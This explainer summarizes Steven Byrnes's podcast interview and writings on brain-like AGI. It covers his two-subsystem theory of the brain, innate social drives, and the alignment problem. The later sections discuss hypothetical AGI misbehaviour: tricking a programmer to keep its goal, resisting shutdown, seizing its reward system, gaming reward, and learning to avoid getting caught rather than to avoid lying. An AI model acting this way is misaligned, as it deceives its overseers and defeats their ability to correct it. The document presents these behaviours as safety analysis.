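# Steven Byrnes on Brain-Like AGI and Its Dangers: The 2025 Future of Life Institute Podcast Interview

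## The interview, its guest and the meaning of "brain-like AGI"

*Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* is a 73-minute podcast episode published on 4 April 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The host, Gus Docker, interviews Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the Astera Institute, a foundation in California. They discuss what would happen if someone worked out the algorithms behind human intelligence and ran them on computer chips. Byrnes expects the result to be far more capable than any person and, unless somebody solves a problem that is still open, indifferent to human welfare. He describes where he thinks human motives come from, compares keeping an AGI under control with giving it something like human social instincts, and explains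 why he expects AGI to take this form. The interview also covers honesty in AI models, how newcomers can help, and how his work fits with other approaches to AI safety.

### Byrnes and his written series

Byrnes is a physicist by training, with a doctorate from Berkeley and a postdoc at Harvard. From 2015 to 2021 he worked at Draper, a nonprofit applied physics laboratory. He told the Future of Life Institute podcast that he took up AGI safety as a hobby around 2018 or 2019. He soon focused on what to do if future AGI works the way the brain does, and he taught himself neuroscience because he knew little about it. A grant let him do this full time from 2021, and he thinks Astera hired him in 2022. His coming from outside neuroscience matters a little because his argument relies on claims about the brain that specialists dispute, and readers have to judge those claims on the evidence rather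 than on his credentials.

Byrnes's employer, Astera, works on neuroscience and neuro-AI (AI research that draws on neuroscience) as well as AI safety, and its *Neuro & AGI* page lists the three as complementary efforts. One reason for combining them, according to its *AI Safety* page, is that finding out that some brain-like approach is much more or less risky than others could shift AI development in a safer direction. Such findings could also give useful ideas to people who want to build these systems quickly, and Astera says it weighs possible harms before releasing code or results.

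The interview summarizes a much longer written work, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which Byrnes published as fifteen weekly blog posts from January to May 2022. The first post covers definitions and motivation, posts 2 to 7 cover the neuroscience, and posts 8 to 15 cover the consequences for AGI safety. He later released the series as a preprint, with the posts as chapters. Byrnes announced a major revision on 23 January 2026 and edited the first post again that June.

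The original series came out before ChatGPT, when Byrnes could assume that his readers pictured AI as a game-playing agent that finds loopholes in its instructions. By 2026 most readers pictured a chatbot that usually does what they ask. Byrnes still treated language models as officially off-topic, but in the January revision he had to mention them in more and more places, mainly to argue that their good behavior does not carry over to the kind of system he has in mind.

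### What Byrnes means by AGI

People use "AGI" to mean very different things. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of its new model GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test. In a *Nature* commentary, which Daily Nous covered in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues do explain what they mean by general intelligence, and conclude that today's systems have it.

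Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean an AI that can do what humans, groups of humans and whole societies can do over long periods, including inventing science and technology from scratch, founding and running organizations, getting around obstacles when a plan fails, and finding resources it lacks. On the podcast he compared it to a new intelligent species that is more numerous than humans and thinks faster. His recurring example is building a company. In the January 2026 revision, the AI must write a business plan, found the firm and grow it over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, all without human intervention. He thought the language models of that month fell comically short of this.

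This is a demanding standard, and most benchmarks do not measure it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent has to explore an unfamiliar environment and infer its own goals, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. These striking results would not settle whether Astra is an AGI by Byrnes's standard, since the test does not require a system to keep a large project of its own going for years. Byrnes says he neither knows nor cares exactly where the line falls between AGI and everything short of it. His argument does not depend on the exact line, since it concerns systems well past any plausible one.

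### Reinforcement learning, reward functions and foundation models

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial. It acts, receives a reward, which is a number that scores how things are going, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, the program's task is to choose actions that maximize the expected total r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, usually with a discount on rewards far in the future.

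Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its reward function gives plus one for a win, minus one for a loss and zero for a draw. No move before the last is rewarded, even if it takes a queen or holds the center of the board. After each game, the learning procedure slightly raises the program's estimates of positions that led to a win and lowers its estimates of positions that led to a loss. It also makes the program more likely to choose moves that did well when it searched ahead. Over millions of games, this produced play stronger than any human's. All of AlphaZero's openings and sacrifices developed from the rules of the game and this reward function.

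Byrnes thinks the brain has a reward function in the same sense. For example, it gives positive reward for eating when hungry and negative reward for a stubbed toe or a punch in the face. He calls these inborn parts of the reward function innate drives and locates them mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, separate from the much larger regions that do the learning. Programmers would have to supply the equivalent for a machine. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, from July 2026, Byrnes stresses that they would generally have to write it in computer code rather than ordinary language, and a computer executes the code whether or not it matches what the programmer meant.

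Foundation models are instead first trained to predict huge amounts of existing data. For large language models, the main kind, this is mostly text that people wrote, and developers then adapt the trained model for use as an assistant or an agent. Byrnes noted on the podcast that as the method changed, researchers went from talking about training environments in the 2010s to talking about training data now. The two approaches overlap, because developers also apply reinforcement learning to language models. Byrnes thinks these models still get most of their abilities from imitating human text, and he doubts that they will ever match the brain in every respect.

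### Brain-like AGI

Brain-like AGI is AGI whose main algorithms resemble the ones behind human intelligence. Nobody has built it. In the preprint of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes describes it as an algorithm "using similar principles of learning and cognition as the human brain". AGI would count as brain-like whether engineers copied those principles from neuroscience or discovered them independently while trying to make reinforcement learning work better.

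Brain-like AGI is easy to confuse with whole brain emulation, which would mean scanning a particular person's brain in fine detail and running the copy. The copy would have that person's memories and character, whereas a brain-like AGI would start with almost no knowledge and have to learn. Engineers could run the brain's learning procedure as ordinary software without simulating neurons, just as a pocket calculator and a schoolchild with a pencil can both do long division.

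Some critics object that intelligence needs a body. Byrnes replies in the January 2026 revision that programmers could add whatever part of embodiment turns out to matter, using a virtual body, a robot or simulated hormones. He does not expect a whole body to matter much, and mentions the Irish writer Christopher Nolan, who had quadriplegia all his life and became an acclaimed poet and novelist.

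The argument about danger does not depend on whether such a machine would be conscious. If an AGI can make a plan and carry it out, the plan affects everyone else in the same way whether or not the AGI is conscious.

On Byrnes's account, a brain-like AGI need not have human motives, because the learning algorithm and the reward function are separate pieces. Programmers could reproduce the brain's learning algorithm and write any reward function they liked. The AGI might then learn and plan much as a person does while having none of the drives that make most people care whether their neighbors are alive. The most harmful confusion about brain-like AGI is the natural assumption that a machine that thinks as people do would also care about what they care about. Byrnes's case for danger depends mostly on the learning algorithm and the reward function being separable, which is a claim about how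 brains are built and could turn out to be wrong.

### Why the algorithm might be within reach

Byrnes thinks people could copy the brain's learning algorithm without understanding what the algorithm has learned. In his view, the common argument that nobody needs to worry about copying the brain because neuroscientists are nowhere near understanding it confuses the two. AlphaZero's learning procedure, for example, is compact enough for a student to study and reprogram, but the trained network consists of many millions of numbers, and nobody can say what most of them do. DeepMind's engineers didn't need to know, because they wrote only the learning procedure, and running it set the numbers.

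Byrnes thinks much of what makes an adult brain bewildering is like those numbers, because it consists of words, faces, skills and habits learned over a lifetime. He estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume runs algorithms that learn their content during life. In his latest annual review, *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) identifies the "secret sauce" of human intelligence as a single large learning algorithm, roughly uniform and centered on the cortex. If he is right, the builders of a brain-like AGI would have to work out the algorithm but could leave the rest to training. They could succeed without being able to read what their machine had learned, which would make it harder to check its intentions by inspection.

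The argument depends on the brain having such an algorithm. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold that the mind contains many specialized inborn parts. If they are right, there would be much more to reverse-engineer. Even a compact algorithm can take a very long time to find, as many short ideas in science did. The argument therefore weakens the claim that brain-like AGI must be centuries away, but it does not show that it is near.

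### A threat to prepare for

In the June 2026 edits to the first post, Byrnes presents brain-like AGI as a threat to prepare for, not as a plan he favors. The name "brain-like AGI safety" can be misread as a proposal to make AGI safe by modeling it on the brain. In the interview, he also calls his work a contingency plan and says that, as things stand, he would "much prefer later to sooner". In the July 2026 FAQ, he says more bluntly that anyone now making this family of algorithms more powerful should stop and work on whether there is a safe way to use them.

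When Docker asked what fundamental limit he sees in foundation models, Byrnes mostly declined to answer. If he is wrong, he said, there is no reason to air his ideas, and if he is right, they might help somebody build AGI sooner. This policy is consistent, but it leaves the audience unable to check an important premise. The same worry about speeding up AGI leads him to concentrate on the parts of the brain that bear on compassion and following norms, because he thinks those matter a lot for making an AGI safe and not much for building one.

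Byrnes also does not try to recruit researchers away from work on language model safety, since he might be wrong about language models and the field is already tiny. He does not think a technical solution would be enough, because companies could ignore it, or adopt it and lose out to rivals with more ruthless machines.

### His forecasts

In January 2026 Byrnes estimated that superintelligent brain-like AGI would arrive in 5 to 25 years, or roughly 2031 to 2051. He immediately added that it might take more or less time, "who knows", and joked that he would bet at even odds on "between zero and infinity years". Timing is not his main concern, and the range is best read as a sign that he rules out little.

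That range is long by the standards of late 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a roundup from that November, that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. These forecasts do not flatly contradict Byrnes's, because Christiano and Patel were reacting to the pace of existing AI, while Byrnes was estimating the date of an invention that he thinks has yet to happen. His forecast was also ten months older.

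Byrnes is much gloomier about the outcome. The billing for *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Shapira's August 2025 interview with him, put his "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe for humanity, at 90%. He repeated the number in early 2026, in a conversation that Shapira published as *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, though he grumbled at the question and said the figure needed all sorts of caveats. The 90% is not based on a calculation. He explained that he has trouble imagining how things go well, and that this is partly a fact about him and not only about the world. His number is higher than his host's, he said, because he expects a new kind of AI with a quite different disposition to replace the present one.

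## How the brain learns and where its motives come from

Byrnes's argument depends on the brain's reward function being separate from its learning machinery, so he has to say which parts of the brain handle each.

### Two subsystems

Byrnes sorts brain areas by whether they do anything useful for the animal before they learn. *“Learning from Scratch” in the Brain* (2026), the second post of his series, proposes that the cortex, the striatum (a group of structures beneath the cortex) and the cerebellum start out producing noise, like a neural network with random starting values, and become useful only through experience. He calls these areas the learning subsystem. The cortex and striatum take up about 80% of the human brain by volume and the cerebellum about 10%, which is roughly where his figure of over 90% comes from.

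The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth, and Byrnes calls it the steering subsystem. In July 2024 he moved the pallidum, another deep structure, from the learning side to the steering side.

Learning from scratch does not mean starting as a blank slate, because the genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns. For Byrnes, the cortex could have 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches and still learn from scratch, though he doubts there are that many.

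Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to "business logic", a programmers' term for code that carries out a firm's particular requirements, such as attaching a certain form when a client has over 100,000 euros in assets. The body's equivalents include raising goosebumps in the cold, or contracting certain muscles and releasing certain hormones to vomit. The steering subsystem also sends reward signals to the learning subsystem. In *Two Subsystems* (2026), the third post, he suggests that these signals are largely why a squirrel's cortex learns squirrel skills and a person's learns human ones, since a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts while a person's might reward high status.

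Sight shows how the two subsystems divide the work. Signals from the eye go to the visual cortex, where a learning algorithm finds patterns in them, and then patterns among those patterns. A copy of the signals goes to the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that applies inborn rules. One rule, Byrnes told the Future of Life Institute podcast, turns the eyes toward anything that looks like a human face. Others put the body on alert when something slithers like a snake or scuttles like a spider.

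The neuroscientist David Linden regards this duplication as clumsy design by evolution, but Byrnes thinks it is necessary. A mouse has to run from a dark shape expanding overhead the first time it sees one, because the shape may be a bird of prey. The genome can connect the escape reaction to a crude detector in the brainstem, but not to the "bird" neurons in the visual cortex, because which neurons come to represent birds depends on what the mouse learns.

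The same problem arises for debt, popularity, soy sauce and every other idea that people have to learn. Yet hearing "there's a spider on your back" can make a person's heart race even if they haven't seen a spider. Something must link the meaning in the cortex to the inborn reaction, and much of Byrnes's theory of motivation is about how that link forms.

### How reward corrects a guess

An actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning program has three learned parts. A model predicts what will happen, an actor proposes what to do, and a critic estimates how well that will turn out. Byrnes assigns the model and the actor to the cortex and the critic mainly to the striatum.

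Suppose someone downstairs feels cold, and the thought "I'll fetch my sweater" arises in the cortex. The striatum guesses how good this thought is, based on what similar thoughts have led to before, and sends the guess to the steering subsystem. During the climb upstairs, the steering subsystem has no other evidence, so it uses the guess. The person keeps climbing as long as the guess is favorable; otherwise another thought would replace this one. Once the sweater is on, signals of warmth and softness reach the brainstem directly, and an actual reward replaces the guess. The difference between the guess and the reward is then used to correct the striatum's future guesses.

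Textbooks write the correction as a temporal-difference error:

error = reward + discount × next value − current value

The values are the critic's estimates at two successive moments, and the discount is a number slightly below one. The critic then moves its current estimate part of the way toward the corrected figure. Suppose the discount is 0.9, the critic moves its estimate halfway each time, and putting the sweater on brings a reward of 10. Both estimates start at zero, and no further reward follows once the sweater is on.

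| Trip | Error on deciding to go | New value of deciding | Error on putting the sweater on | New value of holding the sweater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 + 0 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 8.75 |

On the first trip, only the last step gains value. From the second trip on, value spreads back to the decision, which never earns any reward. With more trips, the two estimates settle at 9 and 10 and the errors fall to zero. If the sweater then shrinks in the wash and gives no warmth, the error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, and the value of holding it drops from 10 to 5.

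Byrnes thinks the brain departs from the textbook in at least two ways. First, it needs fewer repetitions to learn, because the idea "I'm getting my sweater" is active at both the start and the end of the errand, so the critic can connect the two immediately. Second, the brain's critic forecasts something close to the next actual reward, whereas the textbook critic forecasts the sum of all future rewards. He notes that a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds does not seem twice as bad afterward as one that hurts for twenty. These ideas are conjectures, and he says he has worked through his proposed circuit in his head but has not simulated it.

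### Does the cortex start out empty?

Byrnes offers four kinds of evidence that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch. The first comes from newborns. He cites a 2023 paper by the developmental scientists Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and later. They also say their field wrongly credits the cortex with what the brainstem does.

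Other researchers have credited newborns with impressive abilities, such as copying an adult who sticks out a tongue. Byrnes replies that flashing lights and bursts of music also make babies stick out their tongues. For any such finding, he asks whether the experiment is sound, whether the baby could already have learned the behavior, and whether the brainstem could be producing it. A three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds to learn, and learning may begin in the womb. These questions are fair, but together they make the hypothesis very hard to refute by watching babies. To refute it, researchers would have to show that the cortex itself drives a useful behavior the animal had no chance to learn.

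His second argument is that the cortex looks broadly similar throughout, although it handles vision, language, planning and much else. A single learning algorithm fed with different data could explain this, much as one type of neural network can learn to produce text, images or music. This similarity is disputed. One widely used map divides the human cortex into 180 areas, and Byrnes has to treat the differences between them as different settings of one algorithm.

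The third argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. An adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, while the human genome holds less than a gigabyte (under 8 billion bits), or less than a fifth of a bit per granule cell. Byrnes infers from this that the fine wiring is random. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the wiring of similar cells, but he says he is not sure the wiring is random in vertebrates. If it is, the cells that receive the mixed signals have to learn what those signals mean. This is his most specific argument, because it gives a reason evolution could not have filled in the content beforehand. It applies best to the cerebellum, part of the hippocampus and the input layer of many cortical areas.

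Byrnes finds the fourth kind of evidence, his own experience, the most persuasive. He has assumed the hypothesis for years while trying to explain facts about psychology and neuroscience, and he keeps finding explanations that strike him as elegant. This is weaker evidence for anyone else, because he both comes up with the explanations and judges them.

The evolutionary psychologists Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby would reject the hypothesis, because they think the mind has many inborn parts, such as mechanisms for acquiring language and for spotting people who cheat in an exchange. Byrnes can assign an inborn fear of snakes to the brainstem, but not grammar or reasoning about who owes what to whom, so the two sides disagree about those abilities. Others describe evolution as a kind of pretraining, which would give each newborn's cortex useful content from the start.

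In a 2019 critique of pure learning, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador drew a different conclusion from the small size of the genome. He argued that the genome cannot list every connection in the brain, so it must encode compact wiring rules, and that evolution has selected rules whose circuits work with little or no learning. Spiders, for instance, can hunt from birth. Byrnes objects that Zador discusses the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex might differ from the brainstem. This is a reasonable reply to the spider example, since spiders have no cortex, but it does not rule out compact rules that give the human cortex a head start.

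Byrnes says he is unsure whether his view is mainstream, because few neuroscientists ask the question in this form. One prominent supporter is Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialized training signals into the brain. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he calls the two-subsystem picture "a remarkable synthesis". A partly prewired cortex would most weaken Byrnes's claim that engineers need only find a compact learning algorithm. It would weaken his claim about motives only if the prewired part included motives.

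### Is it reinforcement learning at all?

The best-known evidence that the brain does reinforcement learning comes from experiments on monkeys by Wolfram Schultz and others in the 1990s. Neurons that release the chemical dopamine fired when a monkey received unexpected juice. After the monkey learned that a signal preceded the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and their firing dipped when the juice failed to arrive. The error in the sweater example behaves the same way. The interpretation that dopamine signals this error is now less secure, because in 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues reported that dopamine release in mice better fitted a different rule, in which the animal looks back from a reward to work out what caused it.

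The psychologist Amitai Shenhav has broader doubts. According to Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (2026), a write-up of a talk, he finds that his lab's models of value-based choice work well on constrained laboratory tasks but face fundamental obstacles in ordinary life, such as driving while adjusting the radio and talking to a child in the back seat. He suspects that the brain has a single objective and may not represent goals explicitly. He proposes instead that people imagine possible futures and move toward those that would feel better. This is closer to Byrnes's view than the disagreement over reinforcement learning suggests, since Byrnes also thinks that one overall signal of good or bad determines which thoughts survive.

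Byrnes defines model-based reinforcement learning broadly. By his definition, a child who touches a hot stove and then uses what he knows about stoves to avoid it is doing model-based reinforcement learning. Byrnes concedes that the brain probably would not qualify under the narrower definitions in current textbooks. His broad definition makes it hard to dispute that the brain learns this way, but for the same reason the claim supports little. His argument depends on a further claim, that the rewards come from an inborn source separate from what the brain learns. The dopamine experiments don't settle whether that is true of rewards more complicated than juice.

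### Compassion, justice and innate drives

Juice and warmth are easy cases, but Byrnes says that compassion and the sense of justice also grow out of innate drives.

On the podcast, Byrnes distinguished innate drives from emotion concepts. People notice, often without realizing it, that they feel certain things in certain situations, and the cortex stores the pattern as a concept such as guilt or pride. These concepts are unique to humans and vary somewhat between cultures. An innate drive is closer to a reflex, in which two signals in the hypothalamus together switch on a third, and English may have no word for it. Several drives may contribute to one emotion concept, and one drive may contribute to several, so he does not mean that the hypothalamus has a dedicated circuit for compassion. This also makes it hard to compare human emotions with those of other animals. Byrnes knew of evidence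 for compassion in rodents, but when he looked for evidence that rats or mice will work to make another animal suffer, he found none. He could not tell whether rodents lack spite or nobody has measured it.

Byrnes argues that all motives trace back to innate drives, partly through a thought experiment about MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games without being given the rules. If its programmers fixed the reward at zero, every move would be as good as every other, and no amount of experience would teach it to try to win. By analogy, a brain without innate drives would have no reason to prefer anything, including the welfare of others. A critic could accept this but deny that caring about others requires an innate social drive, since the example shows only that a reinforcement learner needs some reward. Perhaps a child who wants food, warmth and novelty, and who depends on adults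 for all three, comes to care about people through upbringing alone. The analogy also assumes that the brain is a reinforcement learner in the relevant sense.

Byrnes bases his empirical argument on rodent research, which has found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control particular social behaviors, including parts of mating. A brain with inborn circuits for these behaviors could well have others for kindness. The critic replies that mating and seeking company are very different from caring about justice, and that mice have a similar hypothalamus but don't make moral arguments.

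Byrnes also appeals to Hume's law, the principle that facts about how things are never imply how they ought to be. He argues that the cortex learns facts, and that no number of facts will produce a desire unless something else supplies one. But Hume's law is about what statements logically imply, and Byrnes needs a claim about what causes desires in a brain. Kantian philosophers think that recognizing a good reason can motivate a person by itself. Even if they are wrong, the desire supplied could be a general wish for approval or comfort that a culture then shapes into a sense of justice. Byrnes agrees that culture matters a great deal and says it works through innate drives.

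Together, the three arguments make it likely that human motives need some inborn source. They don't show how much of compassion is inborn rather than learned from upbringing, which only measurements of the brain circuits could determine.

### Laughter as a test case

Byrnes considers laughter the easiest example to test. In *A Theory of Laughter* (last revised in December 2024), he adopts the old idea that laughter is a play signal, like a dog's play bow, which keeps a mock fight from turning into a real one. He proposes that the brain has a circuit that triggers laughter when two inputs are active together. One input carries some evidence that the stakes are high, of the kind that makes the heart beat faster, and the other carries stronger evidence that they are low. A tickle from a friend provides both inputs, while the same touch from an attacker provides only the first and leads to screaming.

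An earlier version had a third condition, evidence that other people are present, because the psychologist Robert Provine had found that people laugh about thirty times less often when alone. Byrnes dropped it after an autistic reader said it did not match their experience, and after his own later work implied that autistic people would never laugh if the condition were required. He also admits that he can explain away many counterexamples by saying that "high stakes" only approximates the real signal, and he calls the criticism that this makes his account unfalsifiable "totally fair".

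Finding the circuit itself would be stronger evidence. The search would start in the periaqueductal gray, a region of the brainstem. Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023), in *Play and Tickling Responses Map to the Lateral Columns of the Rat Periaqueductal Gray*, found that drugs that shut the region down interfered with rats' play and ticklishness. Byrnes proposes injecting a tracer there that travels backward along nerve fibers and marks the cells that send signals to it. With luck, the tracer would mark only a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus. Researchers could then stimulate each group and examine its inputs. If he is right, one group should receive both kinds of signal and trigger laughter when they coincide. Finding no such group would cast serious doubt on the theory.

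Human data are consistent with the general location Byrnes proposes but do not test the two-input rule. The 2023 review *Functional Neuroimaging of Human Hypothalamus in Socioemotional Behavior* links laughter from tickling to activity in the lateral hypothalamus and the periaqueductal gray, among many other areas. A 2025 review, *The Extraordinary Enigma of Ordinary Tickle Behavior*, concludes that researchers still know very little about how the brain produces the tickle response.

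### Loneliness in mice

Researchers have found the cells behind the need for company. On the podcast, Byrnes mentioned a study from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) published as *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*. They took adult mice that were sisters and shared a cage, housed them singly for up to five days, and then reunited them for ten minutes. They used females because males might fight or mate. In all six strains they tested, isolated mice sought more contact on reunion. The effect grew with longer isolation and levelled off at about five days. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days.

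The team recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus, in six mice from each of two strains. One group of neurons was active during isolation, stopped firing when a companion arrived and became active again when she left. A separate group was active during reunion. Food did not produce the same activity, and neither did restraint or other kinds of stress.

To test whether the isolation neurons cause the behavior, Liu and colleagues used light to switch them on in ten mice that had company and therefore no unmet need, and the mice sought more contact. In another test, eight mice avoided a chamber where the light came on, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant. Silencing the neurons in eight isolated mice before reunion reduced how strongly they sought company. A 2023 preprint of the same work, *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social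 Homeostasis*, also reports that gentle touch activates the reunion neurons, which inhibit the isolation neurons.

This looks very much like an innate drive in Byrnes's sense. The same genetically identifiable cells do the same job in different mice, they respond to a simple physical cue, and their activity feels bad until the animal finds company. But the groups were small, and the main experiments used only females. The study also shows only that mice need contact, not that they care how their companion feels. Byrnes called the work inspirational and useful context, but said it did not help him very directly.

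### From loneliness to sympathy

A mouse's hypothalamus can detect company through touch, but a person's hypothalamus has no comparable cue that a friend far away has lost her job. Byrnes addresses this problem in his 2024 post *Neuroscience of human social instincts: a sketch*, where he supposes that inborn detectors for faces and voices train a learned predictor, which eventually responds to the mere thought of a person. Imagining how a friend feels also produces a faint version of that feeling in one's own body. The steering subsystem then has two signals, one for "another person" and one for "distress", and can respond to the combination with a negative reward. If the other person is an enemy, the reward might be positive.

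Two sequels from November 2025 develop the idea. The first describes a "sympathy reward", which makes people feel pleasure when someone they like seems happy and pain when that person suffers. It can also motivate people to avoid thinking about victims. The second describes an "approval reward", which people get from the thought that others, especially those they admire, think well of them. Byrnes uses it to explain why people feel pride, conform to norms and pursue status. He says it works even when the approval is imagined, so it can influence people who know that nobody is watching.

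All of this is a hypothesis. Byrnes said in the interview that his pseudocode, a program-style outline of the circuit's logic, was probably wrong in its details and certainly did not cover all human social instincts. It was also further from an experimental test than his theory of laughter, because it had more parts and he was unsure of several. The mouse data make it plausible that the hypothalamus contains circuits of this general kind, but nobody has yet identified the cells that would turn the thought of a friend's distress into a reward signal.

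## Why a brain-like AGI could be indifferent to people, and what might prevent it

Programmers could give a brain-like AGI any reward function they liked, but Byrnes said he knows of no obviously good choice. Telling the AGI to maximize a bank balance would obviously be bad, and the ideas that sound good turn out badly when he works through the consequences.

In *The Technical Alignment Problem* (2026), the tenth post of his series, Byrnes defines technical alignment as building an AGI whose motives are the ones its designers intended, whatever those are. Designers might want an AGI that shares humanity's values, or one that designs a better solar cell and otherwise leaves the world alone. He thinks nobody knows how to build either.

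His case that a brain-like AGI would be dangerous by default has four premises:

1. The AGI's motives come from its reward function together with its experience.
2. Nobody knows a reward function that would make it care about people.
3. If it cares about the distant future, it has reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, almost regardless of what it wants.
4. Once it can plan around its programmers, they can no longer correct its motives by trial and error.

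In his July 2026 FAQ, Byrnes makes much the same case against any AGI that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning and search, whether or not it resembles a brain.

### Could a good upbringing do the work?

Raising an AGI in a loving family might not make it care about people, even if experience helps to shape motives. In *Two Paths Forward* (2026), the twelfth post, Byrnes points out that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, sometimes from birth, and that these attempts often end with somebody losing a limb. Affection and firm boundaries work on a child because the child has inborn reactions to them. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety center, compares an AI without such reactions to a psychopath who knows right from wrong but doesn't care.

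In 2017, Jilk and colleagues made a better version of the proposal, which is to install human-like social instincts in the AGI before raising it in a family. Byrnes thinks this would probably work as an upbringing, but doubts that it is practical or necessary.

One problem is that a brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release. Parents can shape the behavior of a child who lives at home, but grown children who move to a distant city often settle into habits that suit them better. Similarly, Byrnes expects the AGI's behavior to eventually depend on its reward function and the real world, and hardly at all on the environment in which its programmers raised it.

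The other problem is that training an AGI with people is slow. Byrnes estimates that computer chips operate about 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running its computations in parallel, an AGI could think 1,000 times faster than a person and get through 20 years of experience in about a week. A developer who insisted on years of conversation with people would fall far behind one who did not. Byrnes said on the podcast that if a training plan needs ten years with flesh-and-blood humans, humans will be extinct before it is finished.

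Byrnes thinks upbringing matters to some extent. People from different cultures have lastingly different ideas of a good life, and an AGI might take irreversible actions, or rewrite itself to preserve its early desires, before later experience could change them. He suggests that it might learn mostly by watching videos of people, which programmers could speed up. His point about time rests partly on competition, so it would be much weaker if governments or developers agreed to go slowly, though he doesn't expect them to.

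### Could programmers reward concern for people directly?

Whatever a reward function measures may diverge from what the programmers want, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In a story that Byrnes retells, a Soviet factory got a bonus for the number of shoes it made from a fixed supply of leather, so it made huge numbers of tiny ones. An AI trained to play Tetris learned to avoid losing by pausing the game forever.

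A brain-like AGI would be smart enough to know what its programmers had intended, but it would not necessarily want the same thing. Byrnes borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens tell humans that they created them and intended them to eat their own children. People could believe the aliens and still refuse to be corrected.

If programmers try to teach an AGI honesty by taking away reward when it lies, they can penalize only the lies they notice, so the AGI's experience fits "avoid getting caught" at least as well as "avoid lying". A reward button that a supervisor presses whenever the AGI does what she meant has a similar flaw, because the AGI may come to want the button pressed and force her to press it.

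Byrnes distinguishes two ways the AGI's motives can go wrong. Outer alignment fails when the reward function gives high rewards for something the designers did not intend. Inner alignment fails when the critic, the learned part that judges plans in advance, wrongly predicts the rewards. Even a perfect critic would not solve the problem, because it would correctly predict that breaking into the reward system and turning the reward up to its maximum would bring more reward than any plan the designers intended.

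Byrnes believes that every reward function based only on outward behavior leads to a badly misaligned AGI, and that the only hope is a reward that also depends on what the AGI is thinking. This suggests a more promising approach. The AGI will presumably learn some concept of human flourishing, so programmers could use interpretability, the study of what a trained model has learned, to find that concept and connect it directly to reward. Byrnes told Docker that this was not a crazy plan, but that it would probably fail, for three reasons:

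- **The concept may be missing.** The AGI might understand what people mean when they talk about flourishing, much as an atheist understands talk of salvation, without having the concept in a form that could motivate it.
- **Programmers may be unable to find it.** What the AGI knows will be a vast collection of unlabeled patterns. Programmers could easily see that the critic had rejected a thought, but not what the thought was or why it seemed bad. Even if they could decode a pattern in ten minutes, the AGI would be thinking at superhuman speed, and a rival company might not stop to look.
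- **The concept may change.** An AGI that wants to do what its owner wants might begin by picturing her as a single, consistent agent. It might then learn that her desires conflict and depend on the situation, and that her brain is made of neurons. It is unclear what its goal would then refer to.

Finding the concept could become easier as interpretability improves. A changing concept seems harder to handle, because the AGI is useful for having ideas that nobody has had before, and its critic has had the least chance to learn about those ideas. People also learn that their friends are inconsistent and made of cells, and mostly go on caring about them. On Byrnes's account of the brain, however, innate drives keep rewarding people for caring.

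### Why almost any long-term goal could be dangerous

Suppose an AGI that wants to cure cancer sees its programmer opening her laptop to give it a different goal. It considers letting her, but that would make a cure less likely, so its critic rates the thought as bad and another thought replaces it. The AGI then considers tricking her into leaving its goal alone. That would make a cure more likely, so the thought survives and the AGI starts to work out the details.

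The AGI doesn't need a survival instinct to reason this way. Byrnes compares it to an exhausted old novelist who refuses to die until the book is done. Money, influence, knowledge and extra copies of itself would also help it cure cancer or achieve almost any other goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

Instrumental convergence comes from what Byrnes calls consequentialist preferences, which are preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks, months or more ahead. Byrnes argues that trying to build an AGI without them would not help much. Programmers might fail, and if they succeeded, the AGI would not do anything of note, because "it's hard to get things done except by wanting things to get done." A less careful company would then build one that did get things done.

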